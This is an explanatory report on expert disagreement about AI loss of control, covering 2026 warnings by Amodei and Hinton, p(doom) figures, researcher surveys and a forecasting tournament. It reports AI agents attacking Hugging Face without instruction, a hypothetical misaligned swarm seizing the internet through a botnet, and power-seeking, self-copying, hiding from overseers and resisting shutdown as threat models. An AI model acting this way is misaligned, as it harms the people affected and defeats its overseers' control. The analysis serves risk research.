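# Why experts who fear losing control of AI disagree about how, when and what to do

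## What the warnings say about how, when and what to do

Loss of control means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Within ten years, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. The idea returned to the news in September 2026, when two safety researchers who had left Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spoke publicly about threats to human survival. Days later, the heads of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development. The Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga reviewed that week's debate in ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) and found no widely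 accepted estimate of how soon a catastrophe might come and no consensus on how likely one is.

### Terms

An AI agent is a program that carries out many-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. It would be loss of control if an agent copied itself to servers in a dozen countries and made new copies faster than anyone could delete them. A chatbot that insults a customer is only malfunctioning, since its operator can switch it off. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They also distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

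Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, cites a more dangerous example that Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, gave in an interview in the *Atlantic*. An AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. Hinton added that a "really smart" system would work out that nobody had meant that, so the example doesn't prove that more intelligence means more danger.

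A civilisational catastrophe is harm that ends or permanently cripples human civilisation. An engineered disease that killed most people would probably count, but a cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would not. This difference is important for understanding the warnings of 2026.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, such as a single system that could do the jobs of both a tax lawyer and a structural engineer. Definitions vary in how much they require. Bengio and colleagues require human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", while Veiga, writing for the Associated Press, uses "a broad range of intellectual tasks", a weaker requirement that AI would meet sooner. Two forecasters who agreed about every technical fact could therefore give different years for AGI. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI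 and far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that outdid the leading researchers in every science at once.

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% thinks there is a one in ten chance of such an outcome.

### Mechanism, date and response

A useful flood warning has three parts: the river will come over the levee, it will happen on Thursday night, and residents of the low streets should leave by noon. A comparable warning about AI would need a mechanism (the chain of causes that leads to catastrophe), a date or at least a rate, and a response that fits both. Fitting both is the hardest requirement, because a response fails if it takes longer than the time available or addresses the wrong mechanism.

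The best-known warning contains almost nothing about how control might be lost, when, or what to do about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority of the same order as nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them. The statement includes an outcome, extinction, and a level of priority, but no mechanism or date. Its two comparisons point to quite different responses, since governments deal with nuclear weapons through treaties and deterrence, and with pandemics through vaccines and disease surveillance.

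The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told CBS MoneyWatch that there were "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-designed bioweapons, according to Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*. Because the statement left these pathways out, people who would have argued over any one of them could still sign. They could also sign while disagreeing about what to do. Amodei, a signatory, wrote three years later that slowing AI down "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone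 much about controlling stronger ones.

That remark comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the most specific warning a company head has issued. It warns of a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. Amodei reasons from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage, and that capabilities are now growing faster because AI is helping to build its successors.

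Hinton's mechanism is more general. An AI system with almost any large assignment will form subgoals, intermediate aims that help it finish the job, and control over people and resources is useful for most jobs. A system much smarter than its makers would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done", Hinton told the *Atlantic*. This requires neither malice nor a particular weapon. Other accounts focus on AI that improves itself in a rapid cycle until people can no longer follow, as the ABC News reporter Max Zahn describes in ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). These accounts can overlap, but they direct attention to different things: network security in the case of the botnet, the goals of AI systems in Hinton's case, and the automation of AI research in the case of rapid self-improvement.

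Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm of this kind "could be capable of" seizing the whole internet. That period is the time until the capability might exist, assuming misalignment stays as bad as it was in July. News reports simplified this forecast. For example, the summary line of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) has swarms taking over the internet "as soon as six months from now", which keeps only the near end of the range. The harm Amodei attaches to the date is "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". He says the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails, but he gives no date for the end of civilisation.

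Even that much precision is recent for Amodei. In January 2026 he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but this too was a forecast of what AI would be able to do. By June he was writing that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" those from biology, but he gave no timeframe until three months later.

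Hinton has also shortened his estimates. He told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to a Chinese-language account of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). The same month he told reporters that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. That is a deadline for acting, and it can pass long before any disaster. Jacob Coxon, one of the researchers who had just left Anthropic, gave a ten-year period for everyone's death, and also wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could happen before the end of the decade.

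On what to do, Altman has said that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but not how much slower. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the AI companies immediately. Next, he wants companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Hinton considers the companies' calls for a slowdown better than nothing but not good enough. He wants government to require independent evaluators to test the models, as in drug approval, and he compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October in calling for a global body to contain AI.

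Amodei's plan addresses the mechanism he describes, since a year or two of extra work on alignment could make a hostile swarm less likely. However, the plan may not take effect in time. Anthropic can admit evaluators on its own, but some of the coordination among companies is legally difficult without government support, and the global step depends on rival states. If the estimate of six to twelve months is right, most of the plan would take effect after the danger it is meant to prevent.

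### Published probabilities

Many warnings give a single number instead of a mechanism or a date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several of these numbers and cautions that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society to others. The table lists four of its entries alongside the figures that 凤凰网 reported for Coxon and, in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), for Hinton.

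| Person | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", unspecified | None given |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | "Doom", unspecified | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | The next few decades |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | More than 10% | The death of all humans | The next ten years |
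| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No figure: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", unspecified | None given |

It is impossible to tell whether Musk, Amodei and Hinton roughly agree, as they appear to, because their numbers may refer to different events over different periods. Hinton and Coxon at least give estimates for the same event, but over different periods. If the risk were the same every year, Coxon's 10% over ten years would compound to about 27% over thirty (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). Hinton's 10–20%, if "a few decades" means thirty years, would come to only about 3.5–7% per decade. Constant risk is a crude assumption, since many of these people expect the danger to jump when AGI arrives, but the calculation shows that similar figures can differ by a factor of two or more in what they imply for the next ten years.

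Hinton puts little weight on estimates of the probability. He told CNN that anybody who gives one "is really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. When a BBC interviewer put Coxon's claim to him, he said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate and that a figure as low as 1% would be silly, but that nobody knows how to make a reasonable estimate. In October he told the *Guardian* that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to get across that something extremely serious could really happen. By comparison, he said, nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

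Read that way, a p(doom) indicates an expert's level of alarm, with a rough minimum. It would be a mistake to average the figures, or to treat the gap between 10% and 99.99% as a measure of how far two experts disagree about AI.

### Expert opinion in early 2026

Bengio and colleagues write in their review that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The review attributes the disagreement to different views of what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it.

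Those views correspond to three conditions that must all hold for control to be lost. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them in harmful ways. People must also deploy the systems in settings that give them the opportunity, for example with access to power grids or cloud computing and permission to run code or move money. Because the overall probability depends on all three conditions, two experts can arrive at the same figure and still disagree about which policies are needed. One may think misaligned goals are almost certain and that only a lack of capability prevents loss of control, which is a reason to slow capabilities down. Another may expect great capability soon and rely entirely on limiting deployment, which is a reason to restrict what AI systems have permission to do.

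The review records some common ground. Experts broadly accept a list of the abilities a system would need, including hiding its behaviour from overseers, acting on long plans and evading attempts to stop it, though they do not agree on the exact combination or level. The review found that existing systems fell short, but its evidence stops before December 2025, and Amodei's case rests on events of the following summer. It also says that managing the risk could take substantial advance preparation, and that policymakers must prepare for something whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". It therefore leaves how and when open, and by design it does not recommend what to do.

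### Two disputes

"Varies greatly" covers two disagreements, because the review pools experts who fear loss of control with experts who dismiss it. Whether the risk is real at all is a separate dispute, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is among those who dismiss it. "Enough predictions", he said in September 2026, and he objected that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton more or less concedes that point, but the two men disagree about what to do about a danger that nobody can measure.

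Sauvik Das, a computer security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that he had yet to see a compelling argument for how an AI catastrophe could materially happen, and that shortages of computing power and good data limit how far models can improve. He finds it more plausible that a malevolent person could use AI to make a biological weapon. It is fair to criticize a warning for not explaining how a catastrophe would happen, but the missing explanation is weaker evidence that one couldn't happen. Peter Slattery of MIT gives some credence to loss of control, yet he told the same reporter that he too saw a lot of uncertainty about whether AI could improve itself in a runaway loop.

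Amodei, Hinton and Coxon all believe the danger is real. They have worked on the same technology, and two of them signed the same one-sentence statement in 2023. Yet they differ widely over how control would be lost, when, and what would prevent it. Why do they disagree, and can governments act sensibly before they agree?

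## Surveys of AI researchers and risk specialists

Surveys can put the same written question to many people, which makes their estimates easier to compare than published p(doom) figures. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, for which the team contacted everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 people received the invitation, which did not mention risk, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The respondents know how AI systems work, but few specialise in risk.

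### Probabilities of extinction

Almost all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In one, they assumed that machines would someday outperform people at every task, and divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The other had three versions, and Grace and colleagues randomly assigned one to each respondent.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
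|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Machines that outperform people at every task have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

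Half of the people who saw the first version wrote 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. A newspaper could honestly report either that the median researcher sees a one-in-twenty risk or that the average estimate is about one in six, but neither figure shows how far apart the answers are. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

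Respondents gave a median probability of 5% to AI advances causing extinction, but 10% to extinction through a failure to control AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error and the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. People may find an outcome easier to imagine once somebody has named a cause. If so, a person's p(doom) depends partly on whether the question names one.

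Respondents asked about only the next 100 years gave almost the same answers as those given no time limit. They may expect any such catastrophe to come within a century, or they may pay little attention to the period specified.

The answers also don't divide the field neatly into worried and unworried people. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

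### Dates for human-level AI

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents estimated when each would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

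Since an occupation consists of tasks, a world that has reached the first milestone should have reached the second, or be close to it. A gap of 69 years therefore makes little sense as a forecast. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years, so this one isn't a fluke.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupations question drew later dates than the tasks question, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before estimating when all occupations would be automatable, people given the occupations question had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last. Working through these examples may have made full automation seem further off. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of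 physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have pictured employers actually replacing staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

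The year 2047 thus depends partly on the analysts' methods. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The same average curve reached 10% in 2027, so a government that planned around 2047 would be ignoring a one-in-ten chance, by the researchers' own estimates, that the technology would arrive twenty years earlier.

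Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation 48 years earlier. The median probabilities of extinction did not change. If the danger lies mainly in having too little time to prepare, as many public warnings imply, we would expect them to have risen. A modest change could have gone unnoticed, because the 2022 extinction figures rest on only about 150 answers to each version of the question. Still, most researchers don't seem to base their estimate of the risk on their estimate of the date.

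AI researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their view of the date differed from a typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

### What respondents expect to go wrong

Most of the extinction questions don't specify a cause, but other parts of the AI Impacts survey hint at the mechanism. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to attain power, which is the behaviour at the centre of Hinton's account. This makes it doubtful that most respondents had Hinton's mechanism in mind, although a researcher can doubt that this behaviour will appear and still put the risk of extinction at 5%.

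Respondents were more evenly divided on rapid self-improvement. Grace and colleagues described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median answer had been the same in 2016 and 2022, so seven years of progress in AI had not changed it.

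Respondents rated their concern about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years and were most concerned about human misuse and social harm. Among them, 86% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, and 73% about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. These ratings mix likelihood with severity, and Grace and colleagues could not separate the two.

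In *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tested whether the people who worry most about AI agree on how it would cause a catastrophe, which a survey of AI researchers in general can't show. They approached 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible. The scenarios included a single superintelligent system, a takeover by many influence-seeking systems, a gradual slide towards goals that are easy to measure but wrong, war, and deliberate misuse.

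No scenario dominated, and the respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely. Most had little confidence in their own estimates, and they also assigned substantial probability to scenarios that were not on the list. The survey predates ChatGPT and the agents described in the warnings of 2026, but it is still the most direct evidence that people in the same profession with the same fear can disagree about what would go wrong.

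### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied a different disagreement, between worried and unworried experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics and only about ten from safety researchers.

Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these two distinct worldviews. But the evidence consists of correlations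 between pairs of statements, which would look much the same if respondents were spread along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed. About a fifth or more must also have agreed with statements from both sets, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated.

Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The main example is instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hinton's point that AI systems with quite different goals would adopt the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, but the detailed results do not support that.)

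Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people can always turn AI off, but familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in that belief (a correlation of −0.30) and about 5% of the variation in the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Some people may also have read the safety literature because they were already worried. Field also had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about advanced technology and a neutral news article, and their opinions hardly changed. One short text is a weak test, but one of the passages was a clear explanation by a leading AI researcher, which should have had a larger effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

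On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.7 and academics 3.4 for the statement that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI. The gaps were larger on whether people can always turn AI off, where the averages were 1.3 and 2.9, and on whether existing methods can produce AGI, where they were 3.6 and 2.4. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but in this sample the safety researchers differed from the academics mainly in doubting that people can always turn AI off and in thinking that current methods might be enough to build AGI.

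### The panel of 272 risk specialists

Some disagreements would disappear if people could read one another's reasoning. The Delphi method lets experts do this. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 specialists from 37 countries. The study ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

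Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is far below a civilisational catastrophe. The damage Amodei expects from a botnet would exceed it without killing anyone.

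The panel estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from each type of AI risk if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The average was highest for "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%. The 95% interval for that average was 16.9% to 26.4%, and individual answers varied more widely. The averages were 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power, and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states. The average was about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, the category closest to loss of control. That average fell to 9% in a second scenario, in which organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

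Saeri and colleagues define the top category, "dangerous capabilities", as AI that could cause mass harm through deception, weapons development, hacking or copying itself, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. Because the definition is this broad, the category gives little information about how the harm would happen, and it overlaps with other categories. The 24 probabilities therefore can't be added together to get a total.

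After three rounds of discussion, the panel still disagreed about the worst outcomes. Most experts' overall severity scores ended up near the middle of the scale, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe still diverged sharply. They disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. By the third round, panellists had had two chances to notice a misread definition or an overlooked argument, so misunderstanding probably explains only part of the remaining spread.

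Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same threshold, and the panellists' written comments on misalignment show how different these could be. One panellist expected that by 2030 AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take a software engineer a week or two, and that a misaligned system could use this ability for sustained attacks on critical infrastructure before anybody detected the problem. Another thought a single superintelligence was unlikely within five years and expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, to do smaller amounts of economic and social damage.

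Both experts answered the same question, and the average of 17% combines views like theirs. Better network security and monitoring of AI agents would help in the first case, but rules about what companies may tell their systems to maximise would suit the second better. A minister who knew only the average would have no reason to prefer one approach over the other.

### Support for safety measures

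Surveys that ask general questions have found the most agreement among experts about what to do. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). They found 98% agreement that companies trying to build AGI should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, submit to outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and hire people to attack the system to find weaknesses. These are real commitments, and Amodei was still asking for outside evaluators in 2026. But a respondent could endorse them all without deciding how much delay or expense to accept, or what a company should do if its model failed.

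Researchers agree less when a question involves a trade-off. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They asked respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the usual objection that a cautious country or company would fall behind. Even so, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

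Field's respondents also disagreed about when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% "eventually, but not soon", and 7% never. Three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". This is a fairly strong shared preference, but the group was tiny, and the answer doesn't specify who would enforce the delay or how long it should last.

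The Delphi panellists assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues did not ask them which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt. MIT's public summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that experts "point to" stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination, but the study team inferred these recommendations from the ratings.

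Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the second scenario short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist attributed much of the reduction in misalignment risk to slowing AI progress and forcing laboratories to adopt basic internal security. Another, writing about dangerous capabilities, listed controls on computing power, compulsory testing before release and incident reports. Slowing the whole field is a far larger intervention than requiring incident reports, yet both count here as "pragmatic". The fall from 17% to 9% shows that the specialists think something can be done about misalignment, but it doesn't show which policies a government should adopt.

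### Selection and framing

People who already worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. The audience at a Harvard University event on the subject answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the discussion began. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The wording was slightly different and the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, but the main difference was probably that these people had chosen to attend.

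The AI Impacts survey is much less exposed to this problem. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive sceptics away. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, which is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the headline figure. However, many of the answers came from people with no developed view.

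The Delphi panel is more open to doubt. Some members nominated themselves, all had worked on AI risk or published about it, and each rated the severity of risks only in their own areas of expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may be more concerned about these risks than AI experts in general. The panel members are also not superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate predictions.

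The framing of a question can affect survey results even more than the selection of respondents. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because a researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to write a whole number would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defense of the median, but it does not explain why naming a loss of control doubled the median, or why asking about occupations instead of tasks added 69 years to the forecast.

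Larger samples would not help with any of this, and neither would different kinds of respondents. For instance, a poll of 241 language models in November 2026 at most reflects published opinion, since the models learned from what people had already written.

AI Impacts also concedes that it is unclear which catastrophes its respondents have in mind. Its extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some researchers mentioned outcomes other than extinction in written comments. If two people both answer 10%, one could be thinking of a lethal virus and the other of a world in which humans survive but no longer decide anything. Finding out would require asking them to explain their numbers and then respond to each other's explanations.

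## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments ask people to make predictions and pay them for accuracy. A survey usually takes one answer from each person, and nobody finds out whether it was right. Tournament organisers follow the same people for months and collect written reasons along with the numbers. They also mix questions about the distant future with questions that can be checked within a year or two. The short-term questions give each participant a track record, which might show whose long-term forecasts deserve the most trust.

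The largest tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. The others were superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government tournament on world events such as foreign elections.

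### The tournament's design

In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked applicants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, explained its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Next, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams, and everyone could revise their forecasts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Cash prizes went to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful.

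Every participant had to estimate the risk of extinction and of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

### Scoring forecasts about 2100

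For questions with an early answer, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula that makes honesty the best strategy. The best-known example is the Brier score, which gives a forecaster who states a probability *p* a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is *q* therefore expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction loses money on average.

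Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction by 2100. Few people care about a bonus in 78 years, and nobody could collect one after an extinction. Survival wouldn't reveal much about which forecasters were right either, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. Suppose one group puts the risk at 3% and another at 0.38%, and an observer in 2022 thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, the observer should raise the second group's chance of being right from 50% to only about 50.7%, because both groups expected survival.

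The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts but were paid for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The idea is that people who can't see a careful group's answer have to work it out much as the group would. Karger and colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid to predict the outcome, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

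It is less clear that reciprocal scoring works for questions about extinction. If the whole group has a blind spot, the method rewards people for predicting the group's mistaken answers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the participants who best predicted other people's answers also tended to see less risk. The top fifth of AI experts at this gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

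Accounts also differ on what the money rewarded. Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised, but Karger says the published figures are mostly the participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing. There were real incentives, but they applied only indirectly to the figures people quote.

### An eightfold gap

The table gives the final median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 experts, depending on the question. The experts include only the AI specialists.

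| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the two groups gave nearly identical answers, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which suggests that the experts don't simply exaggerate the dangers they study. The groups disagreed about events with no past record to extrapolate from.

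Who took part may explain some of the gap. The experts were volunteers, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with only 9% of superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the full report that a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The announcement also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may think the world is fragile in general, or they may expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

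Different timelines explain only part of the disagreement about extinction risk. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. In a follow-up survey, Hadshar reports, participants assumed that AGI would exist by 2070 and estimated the risk of extinction again. The superforecasters who replied went from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The groups disagreed much more about how AI would change the world once it existed. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

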